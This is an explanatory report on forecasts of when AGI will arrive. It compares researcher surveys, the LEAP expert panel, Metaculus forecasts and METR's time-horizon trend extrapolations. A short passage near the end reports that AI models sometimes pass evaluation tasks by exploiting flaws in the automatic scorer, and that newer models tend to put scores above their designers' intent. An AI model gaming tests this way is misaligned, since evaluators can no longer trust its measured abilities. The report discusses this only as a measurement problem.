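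The survey team's main caution about the sample is that it probably includes too few employees of the leading AI companies. In 2023, Grace and colleagues compared public information on 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part.

It is possible to estimate how much this could matter. Suppose that staff of the leading companies should make up 10% of the sample, that none of them answered in 2024, and that every one of them is certain HLMI will be feasible by 2042. Adding them would raise the combined chance for that year from 50% to 55%:

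0.90 × 50% + 0.10 × 100% = 55%

The combined curve from the 2023 survey rises from 10% to 50% over twenty years, or about two percentage points a year, so five extra points would bring the 50% date forward by two or three years. Even under these extreme assumptions, including the missing staff could not move that date from 2042 to 2028. A reader who thinks the staff are right would have to give their opinions far more weight than their headcount justifies, on the grounds that they know more.

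In 2023, respondents who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. They made up nearly two-fifths of the people who dated HLMI and were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, so correcting for their lower response rate would move the date by roughly one year. Grace and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the HLMI date and most of the other characteristics they checked, though with a few hundred people in the comparison they could have missed a modest one.

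Sarma and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential, which would make the dates too early. The vague invitation should limit the problem, and only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts can't have made up much of the sample. But that percentage is also a reason for caution, because it means most respondents know a lot about AI but have not studied when it will match people. The survey also takes only about 16 minutes. Katja Grace, who leads it, writes in the AI Impacts guide to its methods that readers should treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

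### The gap between tasks and occupations

The gap between the dates for HLMI and FAOL has appeared in all four rounds. Each respondent dated only one of the two, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but in 2024 randomly chosen groups from the same research community gave dates 56 years apart. Portfolio reports that the survey team still has no firm explanation, though differences in definition and wording may contribute.

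The questions leading up to FAOL probably explain part of the gap between the FAOL and HLMI forecasts. Respondents first estimate when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last machines can replace, and estimate when that will happen. In 2023, the most common choices were in computing or mathematics, named by 91 respondents, and the sciences, named by 77. Respondents therefore estimate a date for FAOL just after thinking about a very hard case, while those asked about HLMI are not prompted to do so.

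This can't be the whole explanation, because in 2023 respondents gave later dates for surgeons and AI researchers than for HLMI even before they had to think of an especially hard job. Taken literally, the combined answers mean that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people while AI researchers still can't be replaced. Respondents may find it easier to imagine a machine doing each part of a job, such as reading papers or running experiments, than doing the whole job. They may also consider whether employers would be willing to replace people, despite instructions to ignore this.

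Another difference is that only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. If this caused the gap, it ought to matter little for the near future, because there would be less time for a disaster to occur. Yet the gap is already large at the early end of the curves:

| 2023 round | HLMI | FAOL | FAOL wait ÷ HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 2027 (4 years) | 2037 (14 years) | 3.5 |
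| 50% chance | 2047 (24 years) | 2116 (93 years) | 3.9 |

Respondents expected full automation of labor (FAOL) to take three to four times as long as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at both the 10% and 50% probability levels. The gap seems to reflect a general belief that occupations are harder to automate, rather than a fear that war or an economic depression would cause delays.

The assumption can't easily account for the later gap either. Suppose the 2024 respondents gave HLMI an 80% chance by 2098 if science continued undisturbed. To bring that down to the 50% they gave FAOL, they would have to see about a 38% chance of a disruption severe enough to prevent full automation for the rest of the century (0.80 × 0.62 ≈ 0.50). Some researchers may be that pessimistic, but it would be surprising if the group as a whole were.

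News reports usually quote the HLMI date and omit the FAOL date. Quoting only the FAOL date would be just as selective, and would make researchers seem to think that human-level AI is generations away. AI Impacts records a wording Adamczewski suggested for the 2023 results, which avoids the choice by treating the two as one question about when it will be feasible to automate "all tasks or occupations".

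Another result from 2023 supports the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. They then projected each area forward at a constant speed. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, in 2042, which is close to that round's HLMI date and more than seventy years before its FAOL date. The true figure might be lower, because 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and only 17% said it had been faster in the first half. This check is rough because most researchers know one area well, while HLMI requires AI to be good at everything. But respondents were judging progress they had watched happen, which is probably easier than estimating when the last human occupation will become automatable.

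### Doubts about present methods

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey for its panel on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI. Sceptics often cite this result as evidence against short timelines.

The question was whether present methods would lead to AGI, so the answers don't show when researchers expect it. A researcher who thinks AGI needs one new idea, and expects that idea in 2027 and AGI in 2029, would answer "unlikely", as would one who expects no AGI this century. Someone who thinks present methods will succeed after forty more years of larger computers would answer "likely", despite having a longer timeline than the first researcher. In January 2026 Hassabis held a view close to the majority's,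 that AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, and still expected it within ten years.

The result is more relevant to the reasons people give for early dates. Amodei's January 2025 forecast relied heavily on companies spending more on existing methods, and most AAAI respondents would presumably have doubted that this was enough. But Amodei also counted on reinforcement learning and on methods becoming more efficient, which some respondents would have considered part of the survey's "current approaches" and others something new.

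### The Cybernews poll

Cybernews asked about both dates and methods when it polled 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech, they answered the question about AGI's arrival as follows:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| It already exists | 22.3% |
| Within two years | 24.3% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% |
| It is impossible | 3.9% |

Two-thirds of respondents thought that AGI already existed or would exist within five years, and the rest gave later dates or no date. The median answer was three to five years, or about 2029 to 2031, which is close to what company leaders predict and more than a decade earlier than the AI Impacts date.

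The Cybernews survey does not show that researchers have come round to the leaders' view. Its definition of AGI was much easier to meet than the one AI Impacts used, because it covered only intellectual tasks and set no limit on cost. Participants only had to have published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning, which could be a preprint that other scientists had not yet reviewed. They also chose a period from a list instead of giving probabilities, so someone who was 51% sure of AGI within two years would count the same as someone who was certain of it.

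The sample is also small. The 22.3% who said AGI already exists are 23 people, so even if Cybernews had drawn its respondents at random from all AI researchers, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 14% to 30%. Another 5.9% of respondents said that artificial superintelligence already exists, although Cybernews defined it as a system that considerably surpasses the best human experts across a wide range of fields. Some respondents must use these terms very loosely.

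The poll is more useful on the AAAI question. Of its 103 respondents, 54 (52.4%) said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. Sixty-eight respondents thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 19 people (54 + 68 − 103), nearly a fifth of the total, must therefore have said that AGI needs a breakthrough and also that it already existed or was no more than five years away.

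## Panels and platforms that ask everyone the same question

AI Impacts, the AAAI and Cybernews each asked different people a different question, so their results may differ because of the question, the people or both. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks all its members the same forecasting questions. It has surveyed academics, AI company staff, economists and policy researchers about once a month since June 2025.

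### LEAP's members

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys.

| Group | Respondents | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors (54%), 30 of them at top-20 institutions |
| Industry | 76 | 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
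| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors (79%) |
| Policy researchers | 119 | Most work at think tanks and institutes such as Brookings, RAND and GovAI |

Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned that label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

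Experts earn about $167 per survey. The organisers also award prizes for accuracy, scored so that people can expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. The prizes give little incentive on a question about 2050, because the answer will come long after anyone could be paid for it. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey, nearly three times as long as the AI Impacts questionnaire takes, and the median superforecaster spends 90 minutes.

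Company staff were the hardest to recruit. Of the 1,640 industry people on the organisers' list, 57 (3.5%) took part, compared with 8% to 11% on each of the other three lists. The industry group is larger than 57 partly because the organisers sorted people by their current employer after they enrolled. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the experts invited from the original list but only 8% of those who responded. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 14% of the invited experts and 28% of the respondents.

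Murphy and colleagues adjusted for both imbalances by giving some respondents more weight and others less. After the adjustment, top-lab staff counted for 16% of the expert sample, and the main results hardly changed. This suggests that the imbalance in ties to effective altruism had little effect on the results, since the panel has plenty of members with and without such ties. The adjustment is less informative about the labs, because doubling the weight of the few staff who answered helps only if they think like the colleagues who declined.

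### Industry and academia compared

The panel allows a direct test of the common belief that people in the AI industry expect faster progress than academics do. The organisers took 14 questions whose answers clearly indicate faster or slower progress, such as how many hard mathematics problems AI will solve or how many taxi rides will be driverless. Most covered several years and asked for more than one number, so the 14 questions produced 68 separate forecasts. The four groups of experts form six pairs, which gives 408 comparisons (68 × 6).

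The two groups being compared differed significantly at the 5% level in 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%). If all four groups had held the same views, chance would have produced about 20 such differences. The extra dozen are weak evidence of a real difference because the 408 results are not independent. The same people answered throughout, and someone who is optimistic about driverless taxis in 2027 will usually be optimistic about them in 2030 too, so one chance imbalance between two groups can produce several significant differences.

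A test like this can also miss real differences, and the gap between experts and the public helps show how large a difference it could have missed. A randomly chosen expert will give a faster forecast than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, ignoring ties. If industry staff and computer scientists differed by the same amount, a test with 76 people in each group would detect the difference on only about two forecasts in five. Over 68 forecasts, that would still produce about 27 significant results for this pair. But all six pairs together produced only 32, and chance should account for about 17 of those in the other five pairs, which leaves about 15 for this one.

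This rough calculation suggests that industry staff and academics on the panel don't consistently differ as much as experts and the public do. They could still consistently differ by a smaller amount, or differ a lot on a few questions.

The result is also not a clean comparison of industry with academia, because many people in the industry group have much the same background as the academics. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents work for the five leading companies, and another 21 have some other link to a top model or a heavily funded AI company. The remaining 35 entered the panel in other ways, including through the lists of published computer scientists. A test on the 20 alone would reliably detect only a very large difference from the computer scientists. If one person were picked at random from each group, the leading-company employee would have to give the faster forecast about 70%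 of the time.

The 14 questions were about electricity use, investment, drug discovery, AI companions and similar outcomes, mostly in 2030 or 2040. None was about when AGI will arrive. Two people could give the same answers to all 14 and still disagree about AGI, because driverless taxis can spread and investment can double without any system that outperforms professionals in every office job.

The panel members still disagree widely. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty, counting only the cases where the organisers could measure both. Working in industry is a very weak predictor of which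 side a panel member takes.

### Rapid progress by 2030

In the first survey, in the summer of 2025, the organisers described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The average expert assigned 23% to this scenario and 28% to the "slow" one, in which AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform anything. That leaves about half for a "moderate" scenario in between.

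Murphy and colleagues originally presented the 23% as the chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario, but respondents had estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. After readers pointed this out, the organisers corrected the wording in their report.

Two hypothetical panelists could both answer 23% for different reasons. The first thinks there is a 23% chance of spectacular progress, which everyone would recognise. The second is certain that AI in 2030 will be hard to classify and that 23% of the panel will call progress rapid. Only the first thinks there is a real chance that most of the panel will call progress rapid.

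The scenarios are also loose, because panelists only have to pick the closest one. A world slightly more than halfway from moderate to rapid would count as rapid, even if AI had not cured any diseases. Even so, the experts' answers were far from what company leaders were saying at the time. The median expert gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, and half of the experts gave it between 10% and 30%. A few months earlier, Altman had said that AGI would probably arrive by January 2029.

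### The panel's date for AGI

LEAP's organisers asked about AGI itself in their April and May 2026 survey. The experts' median forecast was an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and their median date if that happens was 2050. Together, these imply about a 40% chance by 2050.

Multiplying the medians of two separate answers isn't the same as finding the median of the combined forecasts. Three invented panelists can reproduce the panel's two medians:

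| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly sure it will come | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| Expects a long wait | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Expects it soon or never | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| **Median** | **80%** | **50%** | **48%** |

The product of the two medians is 40%, but the median of the three panelists' own overall probabilities is 48%. The difference comes from the third panelist, who doubts that AGI will come at all but expects it early if it does. With a different mix of panelists, the true figure could be below 40%. The 40% would be exact if the panelists surest of AGI also always gave the earliest dates.

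Panelists are also forecasting when more than half of the panel will be convinced that AGI exists, which could be some time after the first AGI. The disagreement in 2026, when executives at Nvidia and OpenAI were declaring AGI achieved while Hassabis and Legg denied it, suggests that this could be slow. A panelist who expects AGI in 2045 and five years of argument about it should answer 2050. This delay may explain some of the gap between LEAP's date and the leaders' dates, but it would have to last about twenty years to explain all of it.

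Regulation could add to the delay, because LEAP counts only commercially available systems and would exclude an AGI that governments kept off the market. In the next survey, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

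The next survey, in June and July 2026, asked about AI's possible benefits, such as longer lives and faster economic growth, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Both of these surveys used the speed of AI progress mainly as a condition, asking, for example, what would follow if progress were rapid by 2030. The 2050 date comes from the spring survey, and the Institute gives it as a single figure for all of its experts. The 408 comparisons from 2025 are therefore the closest thing to a test of whether industry staff and academics would predict different years for AGI.

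The organisers asked participants twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale that runs up to events as large as the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Nearly three-quarters of the 264 stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a point.

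### Superforecasters since 2022

Superforecasters are a useful check on the experts because they have a record of accuracy and most have no career in AI to defend. When LEAP began, they expected slightly less progress than the experts did. By spring 2026, they expected faster progress than the experts on some questions. Their median date for AGI, on the same 80% condition, was 2047, three years before the experts'. They also expected that by 2028 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The experts expected this by 2030.

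In 2022, the organisation behind LEAP ran a tournament on risks to humanity, which ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One of its questions was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

| 2022 tournament | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27–32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Experts (12–15 people) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |

Superforecasters' estimate of the chance of AGI by mid-century has roughly doubled, from 20.5% by 2050 in the 2022 tournament to about 40% by 2047, as implied by their 2026 answers (0.80 × 0.50). The experts' estimate has changed little, from 45.5% by 2050 in the tournament to about 40% on LEAP. The expert comparison is very weak, because at most fifteen experts answered the tournament question, only five of them AI specialists, and convincing one philosopher that AGI exists is a different test from convincing most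 of a panel. The superforecasters' change is harder to attribute to the sample or the wording. It is consistent with forecasters who followed the evidence in 2022, had too little of it, and raised their estimates as AI improved.

Good forecasters already disagreed widely about AGI at the time. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a small group with a strong forecasting record, gave AGI a more than 25% chance by 2030. The superforecasters had given 1% a few months before. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, and Samotsvety was forecasting a different event, a system able to pass a very demanding Turing test, in which judges talk to a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap. Being accurate about elections and wars a year or so ahead doesn't seem to settle how someone should think about a technology decades away.

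### The survey on economic effects

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a second survey that gave industry staff and academics the same questions. The team contacted 4,866 experts between October 2025 and February 2026, and 147 (3%) finished. That is a low rate, but the survey took eight hours on average. Experts were paid $100 an hour. After removing people who did not meet the criteria, the team had 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals and 25 AI policy professionals. The survey was also answered by 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

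Respondents divided 100% among three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, according to which one a panel of experts would judge the best match:

- In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
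- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can outdo every freelance software engineer and paralegal, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

AI counts as having an ability only if it can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Even the slow scenario therefore includes considerable progress, yet it is the closest option for someone who expects AI to stall.

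Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14.0% chance on average, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. Karger and colleagues group the industry and policy professionals together as "AI experts". The ranges below contain the middle half of each group's answers.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 17–60% | 32–65% | 7–20% |
| AI experts | 17–60% | 30–60% | 5–20% |
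| Superforecasters | 30–66% | 30–55% | 5–15% |
| Public | 20–60% | 30–55% | 5–25% |

The economists and the AI experts gave almost the same forecasts. The 25th percentile of the economists' probabilities for the rapid scenario was slightly higher than that of the AI experts, despite economists' reputation for scepticism about AI. Superforecasters leaned more towards slow progress. Every group included some people who thought slow progress fairly unlikely and others who thought it more likely than not.

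These results support LEAP's finding that expert groups hold similar views, but they are not independent confirmation, because the two projects share several authors and recruited people in similar ways. Any type of person who ignores one invitation will probably ignore the other. The industry sample is also very small. If the 27 industry staff expected faster progress than the 25 policy staff, combining them would hide the difference.

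The groups differ more about what rapid progress would do to the economy. The median economist expects the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s if the rapid scenario comes true, while the median AI expert expects 5.3%. An economy doubles in about twenty years at 3.5% growth and in about thirteen at 5.3%.

Karger and colleagues asked for growth forecasts under each scenario as well as overall, so they could separate disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about how that progress would affect the economy. Suppose two economists both expect 2% growth if AI progress is slow or moderate, and 4% if it is rapid. One gives rapid progress a 30% chance and the other 10%, so their overall forecasts are 2.6% and 2.2%, and they differ only about AI progress. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 14% chance and still expect 2% growth without it, but one expects 10%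 growth with it and the other 3%. Their overall forecasts are about 3.1% and 2.1%, and they differ only about the economic effects. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about economic effects explains more of the spread in experts' long-run economic forecasts than disagreement about AI progress does. A company leader who predicts an economic upheaval and an economist who expects little change may therefore disagree less about when AGI will arrive than their economic forecasts suggest.

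### Metaculus and its two questions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it later. About 1,800 people have forecast when the first "weakly general" AI will arrive, and about 1,900 have forecast when the first "general" AI will. Journalists often quote one or the other as the date for AGI, although the two forecast dates are now more than three years apart.

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) opened in January 2020. A single system has to meet four requirements:

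- It must pass a fairly easy form of the Turing test.
- It must score at least 90% on sentences whose pronouns can be resolved only with common sense.
- It must do as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data.
- It must learn the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms of its first level within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

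The system must also be unified enough to explain what it is doing, for example by describing its progress in the game. An ordinary graduate could pass these tests, which were chosen at a time when AI could not pass them.

The question about general AI uses harder tests. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it and can send images and audio. It must average 90% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject. It must solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, at the first attempt. It must also control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. According to one analysis, summarised by the Longterm Wiki, a system could pass all of these tests and still lack the independence to replace human workers.

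The forecast for weakly general AI has moved in both directions:

| Date of reading | Median date | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | About 20 months |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | Nearly 24 months |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 months |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 months |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 months |

In the eleven months between August 2025 and July 2026, the median moved sixteen months later. It then moved almost a year earlier in three months. Over the same three months, the date for general AI moved from October 2032 to 8 November 2030. It had been April 2033 in February 2026, according to a copy of the question that the Longterm Wiki keeps. Hassabis also brought his date forward during 2026, so whatever the crowd was reacting to probably impressed people inside the companies too.

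The long delay before that is harder to understand, because AI was improving throughout. The rules may explain part of it. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen far more than ten SAT exams, so the strongest systems could be disqualified from a mathematics test they could easily pass. Few people have a reason to train a model on restricted data, or to spend time on a 1980s video game, just to settle the question. Someone must also test the system and announce the result. A forecaster can therefore think that AI reached this level of ability long ago and still expect the question to stay open for another year.

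The October 2026 forecast shows signs of this. Metaculus displays a range around each median, normally the middle half of the combined forecast. For weakly general AI, the range ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029, so its early end had passed a month earlier. Either many forecasters had not updated their answers, or they thought some existing system would turn out to qualify.

The crowd's answers to related questions don't fit together well, either. A smaller group of 357 forecasters expects the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after the first weakly general one. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the other forecasters' median for general AI. Adding medians this way is inexact, and not all the same people answered each question. A superintelligence with no robot might also fail the model car test. But a single careful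 forecaster would probably notice that these dates put superintelligence before general AI and revise one of them.

Metaculus's forecast of November 2030 is close to what Hassabis and other leaders predict, and about twenty years earlier than LEAP's forecast of 2050. Part of that difference must come from who answers. Metaculus forecasters choose their own questions, and people who expect AGI soon may be more eager to forecast it, while LEAP's organisers approached people because of their work or their record. LEAP's standard for AGI is also much higher. A system meets Metaculus's standard if it passes an exam, a coding test and a long conversation and builds a model car. To meet LEAP's, it would also have to outperform nine in ten professionals in every desk job and convince most of the panel that it does. Someone could reasonably expect a system to meet the first standard in 2030 and the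 second much later.

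## Extending measured trends

Surveys, panels and platforms collect opinions, but a forecaster can instead measure what AI systems do and extend the trend to see when it reaches a chosen level. The best-known trend line comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Witkin's highly critical essay *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the graph "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

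### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

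METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks. A task's length is the average time of those who succeeded (the geometric mean, which limits the pull of very slow attempts). For 21 tasks the researchers estimated the time themselves. Each model then tried every task about eight times, and the team fitted a curve to its results:

P(success) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^β]

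Here t is the length of the task, and β controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which in 2025 was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic time scale, so a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours should succeed on about 20% of fifty-hour tasks.

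A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI agent takes to do it. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

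| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
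| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | 16 hours or more | Too long to measure reliably |

The first five rows come from a revision that METR (2026) published in January, with 228 tasks instead of 170. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so those five values are slightly out of date.

The growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The January revision gave a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The old tasks had given 165 and 109 days, so changing the tasks alone made recent progress look about a fifth faster. In August 2025, Greenblatt had estimated a doubling time of 135 days for that year in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Later measurements give about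 four months, or 122 days.

### From twelve hours to a working year

Short-timeline forecasts often extend this line to a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6, the number of doublings needed is:

log₂(2,000 ÷ 12) ≈ 7.4

A forecast of a more reliable system can start from an 80% horizon instead. Mythos Preview's was about 3.1 hours in May 2026, which leaves 9.3 doublings.

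| Starting point | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success: 12 hours in February 2026 | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 80% success: 3.1 hours in May 2026 | August 2028 | Mid-2029 | August 2031 |

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, which would bring the second row forward by one to two and a half months.

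These dates cover nearly the same years as the company leaders' forecasts. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend only to one working month, 167 hours, and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Progress has since been faster than that estimate. Even the slowest of the three rates, extended from Opus 4.6's twelve hours, reaches a month by about April 2028.

### Few long tasks

The evidence is weakest for the longest tasks, where the extrapolation starts. METR's January suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the suite provides little evidence of the limits of its ability. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons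 above 16 hours.

This noise affects the date less than the choice of doubling time does. At a four-month doubling time, starting from the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 hours, gives December 2028, and starting from the top, 66 hours, gives autumn 2027. The twelvefold uncertainty about the model therefore moves the date by about 15 months, while choosing between doubling times of 89 and 207 days moves it by nearly two and a half years.

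Kwa and colleagues were more confident about the growth rate than about any one model's horizon, because a batch of unusually easy tasks would lengthen every model's horizon together. But the growth rate treats every doubling as an equal step, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the steps aren't equal. In a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

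GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes. A trend that starts in 2024 therefore includes much of this easy stretch, so the 89-day doubling time may be too short. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, both already past this stretch, the horizon rose 5.3-fold in nine months, doubling every 113 days. Two models with wide confidence intervals aren't enough to establish the rate, but growth was evidently still fast beyond 30 minutes.

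The 80% horizon is even less steady. On METR's older tasks, Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, and the 80% figure was about the same as for earlier models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Less than six months later, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was three or four hours. An extrapolation from Mythos Preview therefore starts just after a large jump, part of which may be due to noise or the change of tasks.

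Scores also depend on how METR treats cheating. Models sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the automatic scoring instead of doing the task. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find such runs, and human reviewers then decide how to score them. Suppose a model passes 12 of 20 long tasks, three of them by exploiting the scorer. Its success rate is 60% if those three count and 45% if they don't, so the reviewers' decision puts it above or below the 50% success rate that defines the time horizon. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the newest models tend to prioritize a good score over what their designers wanted, so reviewers' decisions will probably matter more.

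### Tidy tasks and messy jobs

Witkin mainly objects that the tasks are unrealistic. A computer can score all of them, none requires working or competing with anyone else, and few penalize mistakes. Kwa and colleagues had already listed these limits and tried to test how much they mattered. They rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing situation. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on the tidier ones, but improved at about the same pace on both.

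If that pattern holds, messiness pushes back the predicted date but doesn't slow the rate of improvement. It may not hold for real jobs, because even the messiest task in the suite had to be scorable by a computer.

In another METR experiment, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on some problems from METR's own software projects. The models' results matched the contractors' times. Most of METR's task lengths likewise come from people new to the work, so a 2,000-hour task on its scale, about a working year, might take an experienced insider 110 to 400 hours, or roughly three to ten weeks. Reaching tasks that take an insider a full working year would require another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 9 to 17 months at four months per doubling.

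Outside software, the trend could start from a much shorter time horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and using a computer, and found similar trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If AI's horizon in some field is a hundred times shorter than in software, and both double every four months, AI would reach any given horizon in that field about 27 months later than in software.

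Work that depends on judgement is even harder to place on the trend line. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR in November 2026, reports new results on longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Yet on the same design tasks, models had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", so perhaps a design can be passable without being worth using.

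AI companies have begun to publish how their agents do on real work. A November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures are far below METR's, in which Opus 4.6 was already completing half of twelve-hour tasks in February. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

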